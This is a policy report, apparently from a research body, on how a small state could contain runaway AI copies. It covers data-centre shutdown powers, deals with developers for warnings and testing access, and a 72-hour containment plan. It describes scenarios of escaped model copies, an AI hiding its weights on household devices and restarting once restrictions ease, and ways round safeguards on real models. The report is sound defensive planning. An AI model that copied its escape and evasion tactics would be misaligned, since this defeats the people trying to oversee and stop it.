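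If 100 copies are running and half of them are in this country, the 50 domestic copies occupy 1,600 chips. Shutting down all 600 megawatts at the three sites stops those 50 but leaves the other 50 running, along with more than 95% of the world's AI compute. At $3 an hour for each H100 equivalent, a full day's halt costs about $39 million in rent. Suspending only the accounts running the copies stops the same 50 and costs about $115,000. The government therefore gains much more from good customer records than from the ability to shut down more capacity. A full halt is worth considering only if officials can't find the copies and the copies are doing more harm within the country than losing every service at the three sites would.

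### Owners, treaties and shared buildings

A foreign owner may be slow even if it wants to cooperate. If the company manages its accounts from headquarters, local staff may be able to unplug a cable but not see which customer is using it. The invented country licenses a data centre only if someone on national territory can suspend an account without permission from abroad. Customer contracts should mention this power so that the operator can comply with the law without breaching the contract.

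A foreign owner also has to obey its own government. Gupta points out that the American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. The host country could therefore order an American-owned data centre to seal a server's records while the United States demands that it hand them over. Both governments would probably want the runaway model stopped, which makes the conflict manageable, but they should agree on a procedure beforehand.

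Investment treaties make a mistaken shutdown more expensive for the government. Many let a foreign company take the government to international arbitration if it seizes an investment or treats the company unfairly. A one-day suspension under a published law is unlikely to count as a seizure, but closing a site for months might. Many treaties have exceptions for essential security, but governments cannot depend on them. After Argentina's economic crisis of 2001, arbitrators disagreed over whether the emergency excused the government's treatment of foreign investors. A government can best protect itself by limiting how long its orders last, giving written reasons and compensating innocent customers.

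Government and military customers are harder still to oversee. The British bill covers data centres that the government operates, but exempts services that handle classified material for the intelligence agencies. Such exemptions are understandable, but a runaway model could end up on exempt machines that the civilian regulator can't inspect. A host country could require each exempt customer to name an official with the clearance to inspect its servers and the power to shut them down. A foreign military customer may refuse, and the government should find out whether it will before licensing the site.

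Gupta recommends that companies keep military and civilian AI work on physically separate infrastructure, mainly so that civilian systems don't become military targets. Separation would also make a shutdown less harmful, including where hospitals and banks share a building with anonymous chip renters. If an operator can isolate one hall with its own network and power, officials can stop the renters' work without forcing the hospitals to go back to paper records. If it can't, the dependency register should list the fallbacks that have to start before anyone orders a shutdown.

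### Britain's proposed shutdown powers

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, proposed giving British ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The campaign group ControlAI worked with him on the proposal, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Under the proposed text, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a minister could use these powers only with reasonable grounds to believe that a network or information system has been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to this, and that it poses a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption of essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

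The practical duties in the amendment are its most useful part for other countries. Data centres would need the equipment to carry out a shutdown, a secure channel for receiving orders and regular drills. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Breaching these duties would be an offence.

The trigger has a serious gap because the amendment covers an AI system only if it is "made available" to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. Escaped copies running on a few rented servers are not available to anyone, and neither is a model still in training. A minister could argue that an escaped copy is the same system as a public chatbot, but a lawyer for the data centre could reasonably disagree, and settling the dispute would take time. Officials would also struggle to show a catastrophic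 risk in the first hour, when suspending one account might be enough.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September, but the British government opposed them. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that a switch would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reproduces both comments.

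The 600-megawatt example supports this objection for copies abroad, but it is a poor reason to have no power over copies at home. If a government did nothing about those, its territory could be used to attack its neighbours, and it would lose the evidence on the servers. It would also have little to offer when it asked other countries to shut down the copies attacking its hospitals.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the UK government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause from the same period that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspection could reveal a danger sooner,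 but a company without British staff or assets could refuse, and inspectors would still need someone with the authority to shut down the chips.

A shutdown power could also be abused. Sobel's amendment depends on what a minister reasonably believes, covers AI that people direct as well as AI that acts by itself, and sets no time limit on a shutdown. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. The High Court could cancel or change requirements and order compensation, but only operators and providers could use this route, and only when ministers use the enforcement powers tied to a suspected offence. A newspaper whose website went offline in a data centre shutdown would have to rely on the ordinary courts.

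Remote shutdown equipment would let an attacker or a runaway model stop a data centre with a forged order, without involving its staff. The invented country therefore has no remote switch. The duty officer telephones the site, the site calls back on a number it already holds, and two employees carry out the order by hand. The procedure adds perhaps ten minutes.

The country's law covers any computing on AI chips, including training and work that no customer has offered to the public. Reasonable suspicion is enough to suspend one account. Stopping a whole site or cutting its power requires evidence that narrower measures have failed or would come too late, and the agreement of a minister and the head of civil protection. These orders last 12 hours, and anyone who loses a service because of one can challenge it in court.

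## Bargaining for access and information before a crisis

A small country that hosts no frontier labs can order its own data centre to stop a runaway model. But only the developer can tell officials which versions share the fault and whether the company's own copies are secure, and the country cannot compel a foreign company to respond. It has to obtain a promise to provide this information before a crisis, while it still has time to offer something in return.

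### Five requests

A country without a frontier lab could make five requests to developers, their home governments or both.

| Request | In practice | What the country could offer | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | The developer calls the country's cyber agency when it calls its own government | Incident data from hospitals, banks and data centres | Permission to sell to essential services |
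| Testing access | The country's specialists test a model before or soon after release | Testing skill, and a secure place to work | Public contracts for untested models |
| Emergency contact | A named engineer answers at any hour and can recognise the company's own model | A duty officer who does the same, and help with collecting evidence | A licence for a new data centre |
| Continued service | Notice before a withdrawal, and an older model to switch to | Long contracts; sites and electricity | Future contracts; chip-making equipment and parts, if the country makes them |
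| A say in pausing and resuming | The developer consults the country before a planned pause and explains why the model is safe to bring back | Reports on how the pause affects patients and payments | Approval to reconnect the model to essential services |

Anthropic has already promised the United States some of this access and information. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published when the American export controls ended on 30 June, commits it to giving designated government partners early access to models that matter for national security. Anthropic will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and share its threat reports with them before publication. It is also creating a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

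Another government could ask for the same terms as the US government. Adding another contact to a notification list takes a company almost no effort, although the US government might object to other governments being notified at the same time. The American terms mainly concern misuse, so the country would need to add loss of control.

Continued service is harder to promise because a contract cannot override an export order, but it can soften the order's effects. The June order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a hospital whose contract provided for an automatic switch to an older Anthropic model could have kept working. That clause would not help if Anthropic lost control of its own servers and had to shut everything down.

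A country can reasonably ask a developer for notice of a pause and for evidence before the model returns. It should not ask for a veto over pauses, because a developer trying to contain an escaped model can't wait for 20 health ministries to agree.

### Who got access to Mythos

Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a preview version to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets defenders find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says the 12 partners Anthropic named were mainly American technology companies and banks. American government agencies and Britain's AISI also had access, and AISI published its test results that month. In mid-May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability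 Board. The briefing would give financial officials in other countries some information but would not let them test the model.

The European Union had to press for access. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A week later, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model and began contacting member states, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Glasswing. Competition from OpenAI may have helped, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

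On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Each partner had to meet security requirements first. The company chose organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few organisations in a country of six million would qualify. The Free Press Journal listed Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries, and 9to5Mac (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and Samsung had joined. Only the organisations received access, so having a partner in Germany did not give the German government a right to test anything.

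ENISA had now been offered access to Mythos but did not yet have it. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks about how the European side would keep the model secure. The two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Money was probably a smaller problem. The Next Web gave the price for Glasswing participants as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text). At those prices, a large test with two billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens would cost $75,000.

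The American export controls of 12 June then cut off close allies along with everyone else. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an American official said that the government acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, and that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. A foreign government with no testers of its own could not judge which account was more accurate or how long the dispute might last.

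American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. The US government approved more than 100 of them on 26 June, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still discussing international partners' access with American officials.

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public on 10 September, three months after Anthropic had promised it, and the agency still had no access to the newer version 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Britain's institute had been testing Mythos 5 in July, more than six weeks before ENISA's access became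 public.

It is unclear how much of ENISA's wait was due to export controls and how much to the security talks. A country can at least shorten the talks by preparing a secure room, cleared staff and a draft contract before it asks for access to a model. Britain's head start fits the idea that skill in testing models earns access, but Britain is also a close American ally, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

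Testing access also does not guarantee a warning. None of the reported terms requires Anthropic to tell ENISA about an incident, and an agency testing one version may not learn that a newer one has escaped.

### Which kinds of leverage work in a crisis

| Leverage | Time to take effect | Risk of using it as a threat | Use to a small state acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident data and server logs | Hours | Containment slows down everywhere, including at home | High |
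| Testing skill | A year or more to build, then days | The developer ends voluntary access | Moderate, in a narrow field |
| Public contracts | At signing or renewal | Hospitals lose a useful service | Low |
| Market access | Months or years | Tariffs, or loss of the model | Very low |
| Sites and electricity | Months or years for new sites | The developer builds elsewhere | Low, unless the sites are large |
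| Chip-making equipment and parts | Perhaps months for parts, years for machines | Tariffs, or loss of military support | High, but very few states have it |

The Netherlands and Taiwan have the strongest positions in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest manufacturer of chips designed by other firms, including Nvidia. If either government stopped exports, it could severely slow the growth of American AI over several years. But chips already in data centres would keep running, along with any runaway model using them.

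The Netherlands and Taiwan would also suffer if they carried out a threat to withhold exports. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls export controls on ASML's machines an "appealing desperation move" that might go against Dutch economic interests. ASML also needs American parts, which Washington could withhold in return. Taiwan would be cutting off the country it most depends on for help against China.

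Their position is more useful as an ongoing reason for the United States to treat them well. It helps them negotiate a treaty on access, though it didn't exempt either of them from the June order.

The invented country can bargain with its market and its United Nations vote. Its six million people are less than 0.1% of the world's population, and even if they spent ten times the world average on AI, they would provide only about 0.7% of a developer's sales. Its 10,000 AI chips are also less than 0.1% of the world total. Banning a model would disrupt the country's own hospitals long before it affected the developer. Its vote can't bind a company, but it might win support from larger countries that want a majority in the UN.

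Ten similar countries acting together would account for about 7% of a developer's sales, which it would want to keep. The developer could still offer one of them a better deal to leave the group. The American government could also retaliate on trade or defence, where the group might not be united.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also doubts that outside regulation can do much. If many countries passed laws that slowed the spread of AI, developers would invest less ambitiously, but their home markets might be enough to sustain progress. EU law is a partial exception because the market is large and the AI Office can restrict a model, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, still waited months for access to Mythos 5.

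A small state can sign an agreement before a crisis that promises an AI developer quick access to evidence in exchange for quick answers. During the crisis, the developer may want the state's server logs, or a hospital's account of what an agent did after it escaped. Withholding this evidence at that point to extract a concession would be reckless, since it could prolong the attack at home.

### Alignment or coordination

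Chatham House says middle powers (influential countries other than the United States and China) can choose between alignment and coordination. A country that aligns offers an American or Chinese company public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for advanced models. Chatham House accepts that this makes some countries safer, but warns that it doesn't guarantee access in a crisis. The American order nine days later supported the warning.

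The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the best example of successful alignment. In a separate paper on sovereign AI, Chatham House describes how the UAE used its money, energy and location to obtain advanced models and a place in Stargate, an American-led programme to build data centres. Leicht credits the UAE with persuading the United States to change its rules on chip exports. Most small countries have much less to offer. Chatham House advises aligned countries to seek a written agreement that guarantees access and states when either side may suspend it. A country could ask for the suspension clause to require notice and a transition period for hospitals.

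Middle powers can coordinate by sharing information and bargaining as a group. Chatham House thinks they can appeal to two interests they share with AI companies: customers' trust and stable systems. It suggests Switzerland, Singapore or the United Kingdom could host private channels for use in an emergency.

Joint bargaining is the more promising option for a country with little to trade, but groups take time to agree. The EU is the most developed such bloc, and it still received Mythos 5 later than Britain. In the first hours of a crisis, the emergency channels could be more useful than joint bargaining if someone at the company has agreed to answer.

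Countries can also combine the approaches. Chatham House's paper on sovereign AI discusses hedging, in which a government buys from several foreign suppliers and builds its own systems where independence is essential. Japan does this with American cloud services and Japanese-language models. Hedging provides a fallback when one supplier fails, but it requires skilled staff and may make every supplier's government suspicious.

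### Carnegie's four scenarios

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, argues that the right strategy depends on how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of open-source and other cheap alternatives. Combining these two variables gives four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

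In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI progress is fast and the gap is large, which gives the United States both the motive and the ability to keep the best systems to itself. Winter-Levy and his colleagues recommend that middle powers find a part of the supply chain that others can't easily replace. They expect this to help in almost every scenario, and to help most where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing.

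If the gap between open-weight and frontier models were small, losing access to a frontier model would be easier to cope with, because hospitals could switch to an open-weight model that was nearly as good. But a small gap could also make loss of control harder to manage. If hundreds of organisations could run a model close to the frontier, an agreement with three or four developers would cover only some of the possible sources of a crisis. A government should therefore also seek emergency contacts at companies that publish open-weight models.

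### A joint frontier model

Leicht would prefer middle powers to become useful parts of an American-led supply chain. If that fails, he sees a frontier model of their own as the only certain protection against exclusion. In an interview recorded on 19 June 2026, he told the podcast host Tom Reed that a group of allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years. The group might include European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

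He expected the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would put it close to $600 billion by December. Those countries together have roughly 750 million people, so if they split the original $500 billion by population, a country of six million would pay about $4 billion.

The project would also need around three million advanced American chips and, at first, probably American coding agents. The United States could refuse to supply either, or retaliate with tariffs or reduced intelligence cooperation. Leicht thinks that no treasury would happily pay its share without a way to earn the money back, and that the project probably won't happen.

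A joint model could keep hospitals running through an American withdrawal, so it is a strong answer to the request for continued service. It would do little for the other requests. Its owners would still need information from OpenAI or Anthropic if either company lost control of a model. They would also be running their own frontier developer, with the same risk of losing control.

### Pauses and binding guarantees

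An article in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers not to develop their own frontier models but to bargain with the United States, which needs allies in its competition with China. They could host secure data centres or invest in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. The article adds that they should be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States refuses, because their threats would otherwise have little effect. Leicht, by contrast, worries that desperate countries will accept Chinese infrastructure and become dependent on it.

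The article's most extreme proposal is a "kill switch" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access to AI. This would be particularly dangerous in a loss-of-control crisis. A developer might withdraw a model to contain it, and allies who mistook the withdrawal for a hostile act could attack while the company was regaining control.

According to the article, middle powers should demand a pause or slowdown in AI development if the United States seems likely to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The article says the United States might refuse, because pausing would mean giving up a great deal if the risk from AI itself seemed low. After a serious loss of control, that risk would no longer seem low, and the American government might want a pause too. Other countries might then have more influence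 over when the pause ended than over whether it began, so they should write their conditions for resuming development in advance.

The article also proposes that any superintelligence should refuse to help crush other nations. For this guarantee to be fully binding, the United States would have to be unable to retrain the system or switch it off. The article concedes that this would be very hard to verify and might seem insane to Americans. Such a guarantee would also come close to deliberately creating a loss of control. A government's promise is easier to break, but people can correct it if it turns out to be a mistake.

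### What the invented country offers

The hypothetical country negotiates jointly with the three neighbours that signed its warning agreement, one of which has 600 megawatts of AI computing capacity. The four countries offer developers new sites there, a shared secure test room, and server logs within two hours of an incident. The country's three AI specialists concentrate on testing AI agents used in hospitals in the local language, which large institutes are unlikely to do well.

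In return, the four governments ask each developer for a contact who answers at all hours, a warning at the same time as it warns its home government, and an older model that hospitals can switch to. They put the same terms in every new contract for essential services, along with a monthly test call. An existing three-year contract might run to its end without these terms, so the governments ask for the emergency contact immediately, in a separate agreement.

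If a developer refuses, hospitals may still use its models, but only for tasks that staff have recently shown they can perform without them. The restriction may not persuade the developer, but the four countries can keep it anyway, because it places little burden on them and leaves their hospitals less vulnerable if the models are suddenly withdrawn.

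## Containing damage and restoring services in the first days

At 06:00 on a Monday, a neighbouring government calls the invented country's cyber agency. AI agents have been switching off substations in the neighbour's power grid, which they reached through the accounts of a company that maintains both countries' grids. Nobody knows whose model the agents are running on, and nothing has failed in the invented country yet.

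### The first 72 hours

The country has prepared a sequence of nine steps. The times are planning assumptions, and many of the steps overlap.

| Hours after the warning | Step | Choice | Sign that it is going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Confirm the warning | Act on a credible call, or wait for proof | Officials are still debating whose model it is |
| 0–1 | Convene the decision-makers | A small group that can give orders, or every ministry | Operators receive conflicting orders |
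| 1–2 | Protect the most exposed systems | Which services to defend first | Specialists go to whoever called last |
| 1–3 | Restrict AI agents' permissions | Let agents read records but not change them, or switch them off | A blocked agent's work continues from another account |
| 1–6 | Isolate networks | Close one connection, or all of them | Traffic still crosses a link that staff thought they had closed |
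| 2–4 | Inform the public | Publish a short message now, or wait for more facts | People follow instructions the government never gave |
| 2–8 | Switch to fallbacks | Before a service fails, or afterwards | Work piles up faster than staff can clear it |
| 3–12 | Ask for help | A specific request to a known partner, or a general appeal | Foreign specialists arrive but have no access and no instructions |
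| 24–72 | Begin restoring services | Reconnect quickly, or check each system first | The same activity returns after staff reconnect a system |

The duty officer calls the neighbour back on a number she already has, then asks the power company whether the maintenance accounts were active overnight. In RAND's exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues found that governments needed to know who was behind the attack in order to shape their international response. The invented country will need to know this before it asks a developer to act, but the power company can close the maintenance accounts without waiting to find out.

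By 07:00 the heads of civil protection and the cyber agency are on a call with an AI specialist and people who can speak for the power company, hospitals, banks and telecommunications companies. To cover 72 hours in eight-hour shifts, each person on the call needs two deputies. The people on each shift write down which accounts and connections they have closed, because the next shift might otherwise reopen them.

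The country's own AI agents may run on the same model as the attackers. Until officials know more, they let agents in essential services read records but not change them or log in to other systems. Technicians enforce this by cancelling the passwords and access keys that would let the agents do more, since a faulty agent might ignore an instruction to stop. The cyber agency keeps one AI tool for reading logs, which runs an open-weight model on machines with no outside connection.

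For isolating networks, a small country can borrow a plan. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published guidance with international partners on disconnecting the computers that control physical equipment. NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's cyber security centre, has published it too. The guidance gives an example of a fictitious electricity company that closes its connections in five stages:

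1. Stop staff who work remotely from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Cut all connections between the control systems and other networks in the company.
4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. Isolate the control systems completely.

The company should decide in advance what triggers each stage. On Monday, the invented country's power company starts the first stage at once and moves to the third if anyone tries to use the maintenance accounts. Before it cuts the last links, it calls in people to run substations by hand, since an unnecessary shift costs far less than a blackout. Technicians then test whether any traffic still gets through. Isolation also creates risks, because the systems miss security updates and staff have to carry files on memory sticks that could be infected.

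### Classes of containment

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, sorts containment into three classes by how much disruption to infrastructure the incident justifies.

| Class | Containment | Example in the invented country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Targeted measures, at most closing a single data centre | Suspending one customer's account |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on data centres, networks or robots | Blocking foreign traffic nationwide |
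| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, such as power and factories | Switching off the national grid |

Gruetzemacher suggests that a government should use a class of containment when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment would cause. This rule leaves out the chance that containment fails. If blocking foreign traffic costs $100 million a day and has a one-in-four chance of stopping an attack, it is worthwhile only if success would save more than $400 million a day. The chance of success will often be low for a country without a frontier lab, because Class 1 works only if the AI system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach.

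The framework also distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accident, AI systems may interact too fast for people to intervene. For example, hospitals' AI purchasing agents might outbid each other until pharmacies run out of a drug. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off like the ones that halt stock markets. People can reset it after a check, and if it fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

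Because an adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it, they have to escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Officials may not know in the first hour which kind of incident they face, and the framework helps them little because it doesn't cover detection or verification. The invented country therefore starts with measures it can reverse within minutes, but lifts them only after verifying that the threat is gone.

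Containment stops the damage from growing but may leave the AI system intact. If responders lift the restrictions before removing it, the damage could resume. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical system that hides its weights on household devices, with a program that monitors the news and restarts the model when restrictions ease. A stolen password that nobody has cancelled could also let an attacker return. Gruetzemacher recommends bringing affected systems back in a limited "safe mode" while technicians check them.

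Gruetzemacher argues that resilience measures such as stockpiles and manual systems would make it easier for leaders to order a network shutdown. A leader who expects a shutdown to leave people without food or medicine may refuse to order it, or order it too late. Gruetzemacher adds that credible preparations might deter an AI system from trying to seize control. This is speculative, because the system would need to have information about the preparations and avoid attempts that were likely to fail.

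Leaders sometimes order a shutdown before society is ready for one. In 2021, Ireland's health service disconnected its entire network on the day of a cyberattack, although it had no adequate plan for recovering from one on that scale. But a leader asked to switch off a national grid would have much stronger reasons to hesitate. Preparation could also make leaders too willing to order a shutdown, so the time limits on emergency orders still matter in a well-stocked country.

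### RAND's three measures of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three ways to fight an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the American government's survival. He chose measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Gruetzemacher was one of his peer reviewers, so the two papers are not fully independent.

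- **Nuclear explosions in space** would send out electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. Buildings might protect the data centres, while the power grids that people need could suffer badly. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.
- **A global internet shutdown** could stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. The internet has so many routes and owners that a complete shutdown is probably impossible, and even a partial one would disrupt payments, public safety and the response itself.
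- **Specialised AI tools** could hunt the runaway system or use up the computing power it needs. They are still speculative, and they might escape control too.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that countries should coordinate before a crisis. The options suit countries without a frontier lab even less. Most of these countries have no nuclear weapons, and those that do, such as France and India, would face the same risk of retaliation. No country without a frontier lab controls enough of the internet to shut it down. A tool able to defeat a highly capable AI system might require something close to a frontier model.

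A small country could still suffer the consequences if a larger one tried any of them. The smaller country might get no warning and have no say, so its plans should allow for foreign networks becoming unreachable without explanation.

### Blocking foreign traffic

In April and May 2007, attackers flooded Estonian government, bank and news websites with junk traffic after the government decided to move a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn. The attacks lasted three weeks, according to NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*. Estonia briefly blocked all international web traffic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Estonian denial of service incident*.

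Estonia's narrower measures are a better model. According to Infosec Institute's *Estonia*, defenders traced attacks to hijacked computers, mostly in the United States, and emailed network operators worldwide to ask them to block the traffic at its source. They had deflected the attackers by dawn. According to the same source, technicians also blocked foreign addresses from the websites under attack while keeping the sites open to people in Estonia.

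These methods worked against attackers who relied on volume. CCDCOE's *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)* reports that the largest floods carried 90 megabits a second, less than many home connections can handle today. Blocking traffic at the border keeps a flood out, but an AI agent that has already left a program running inside the power company may no longer need the foreign connection.

In the invented country, the value of a national block depends on the scenario. If a developer had withdrawn its model, a block would only make matters worse. If copies were running in the domestic data centre, a block would protect other countries but leave the copies free to attack local hospitals. It would help most in the Monday attack, where the agents are abroad, though they might still get around it through satellite links. A block would also cut hospitals off from their foreign cloud and login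 services, and the cyber agency from foreign specialists unless it had other ways to reach them.

The cost of an internet shutdown is hard to measure. Egypt shut down internet and mobile services for five days in 2011, and the OECD estimated at least $90 million in lost telecommunications revenue, not counting losses to other businesses.

Costa Rica offers another partial comparison, because it had to shut down its tax and customs systems after criminals attacked its finance ministry in 2022. *The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response* (Lostri and Wood, 2023) cites estimates of the cost of delayed trade, from $38 million a day to $125 million in 48 hours. The higher estimate came from the country's chamber of foreign trade, and some of the delayed shipments presumably went through later. Even so, a country of similar size that blocked all foreign traffic for 72 hours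 could easily lose more than $100 million.

The invented country has therefore approved only a narrow block in advance. Operators can cut foreign traffic to control systems and to websites under attack, while keeping a short list of foreign addresses open for hospitals, banks and neighbouring cyber agencies. A national block needs a minister's agreement and lapses after 12 hours.

### Ireland's health service in 2021

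On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted computers belonging to the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health system. The HSE had about 70,000 devices in 4,000 locations, and it shut down its whole network, disconnecting devices whether or not the attack had reached them. It took 130 days to decrypt every server and restore 99% of its applications, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022).

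Radiation treatment stopped at five centres, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent patients. Staff could still take X-rays, but they couldn't look up old images or share new ones. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Some hospitals whose own systems were healthy had problems mainly because the HSE had cut off the national ones.

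Something similar had happened in England during the WannaCry attack. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* counts 34 infected hospital trusts and another 46 that were disrupted without being infected, either because they took precautions or because they shared systems with infected organisations.

The attackers in the Irish case first got into an HSE computer on 18 March, eight weeks before they struck. On 12 and 13 May, Beaumont Hospital and the Department of Health noticed suspicious activity and acted in time to prevent widespread encryption. The department spent about €650,000 on its immediate response and had its email back by 20 May. On 13 May, the HSE's security team also received an email from its antivirus supplier about unhandled threats, but the HSE did not stop the attack. The HSE was far larger and might have struggled even with a quicker response,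 but the contrast is still good evidence for acting on a warning before anyone has proved how serious it is.

The HSE was also lucky that the criminals posted a link to a decryption tool on 21 May, even though it had not paid the almost $20 million they demanded. Mandiant, a security company the HSE had hired, tested the tool and built its own version, and decryption began on 24 May. Restoring everything from backups, mostly on disks and tapes, would have taken much longer.

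Hospitals where the attackers had been active reconnected in three stages, called "gateways". They first restored internal systems without the internet, then allowed some internet use, and finally returned to normal. Mandiant had to check each hospital's systems before they rejoined the network. The same stages would suit recovery from an AI incident, because technicians could check whether the harmful activity had returned before moving to the next stage.

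The number of machines also limits how much anyone can restore in 72 hours. If checking a machine takes half an hour, 70,000 machines take 35,000 hours, or 35 days for 100 technicians working ten hours a day. That team could check 2,000 machines a day. The invented country has therefore chosen its first 2,000 in advance, starting with emergency calls, electricity control and intensive care.

The HSE spent €51 million on the attack in 2021 and later estimated that security improvements would cost almost €657 million over seven years. The €51 million excludes much of the extra staff time, including hours spent keeping paper records and then entering them into computers. The HSE also never recovered some of the lost data.

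### Costa Rica in 2022

Conti, the criminal group whose software had hit Ireland, gained access to Costa Rica's systems on 11 April 2022. According to Lostri and Wood, the technology ministry found out on 17 April from the group's post on the dark web, although the finance ministry had already been dealing with the attack for days. The attacks affected 27 public bodies, nine of them severely.

Costa Rica's government set up a situation room with the president's office and the main ministries. A separate technical team decided what to do and managed offers of help, so foreign specialists had somebody to report to. Spain, which already had a cooperation agreement with Costa Rica, sent specialists and 100,000 licences for an anti-ransomware tool. Israel supplied intelligence. The United States sent a team of experts, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Microsoft and Cisco provided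 free tools.

When Costa Rica's new president took office on 8 May 2022, officials thought they had the ransomware attack under control. He declared a national emergency to release money for the response. On 31 May another group, Hive, used stolen passwords to attack the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. The fund had to shut down its critical systems, including digital health records, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*.

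Jorge Mora Flores, who was the technology ministry's head of digital governance when the attacks began, said the change of government and the lack of continuity in the response teams had given the criminals an opportunity. A crisis plan can keep the technical team in place through a change of government until all stolen passwords are cancelled.

Costa Rica had spent more than $24 million on its response by June 2022, and eight months after the attack it still hadn't restored everything. QCostarica's *Costa Rica did not pay hackers, rather millions to restore data* reports that some patients' records, including cancer records, were permanently lost. Temporary arrangements also caused mistakes. After the attack disrupted the payroll system, the Ministry of Health made excess salary payments, and an audit examined how it was recovering them.

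Help with rebuilding arrived much more slowly. Almost a year after the attack, the United States announced plans for $25 million in support, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023). A further $9.8 million would help set up a security operations centre by 2026, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023). In the first days, Costa Rica relied mainly on partners it already had. Few other countries were competing for those partners' help, whereas a runaway AI system could attack dozens of countries in the same week.

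### Where an AI system differs from ransomware

The criminals who attacked Ireland and Costa Rica wanted money, and in Ireland they handed over the decryption key. A runaway AI system might have no use for a ransom, and there might be no key to hand over. Buying a web address was enough to stop WannaCry because the program followed fixed instructions, but an AI agent could change its method when the old one failed. Hive's attack on Costa Rica is a closer comparison because the attackers found a way back in through passwords the defenders had missed.

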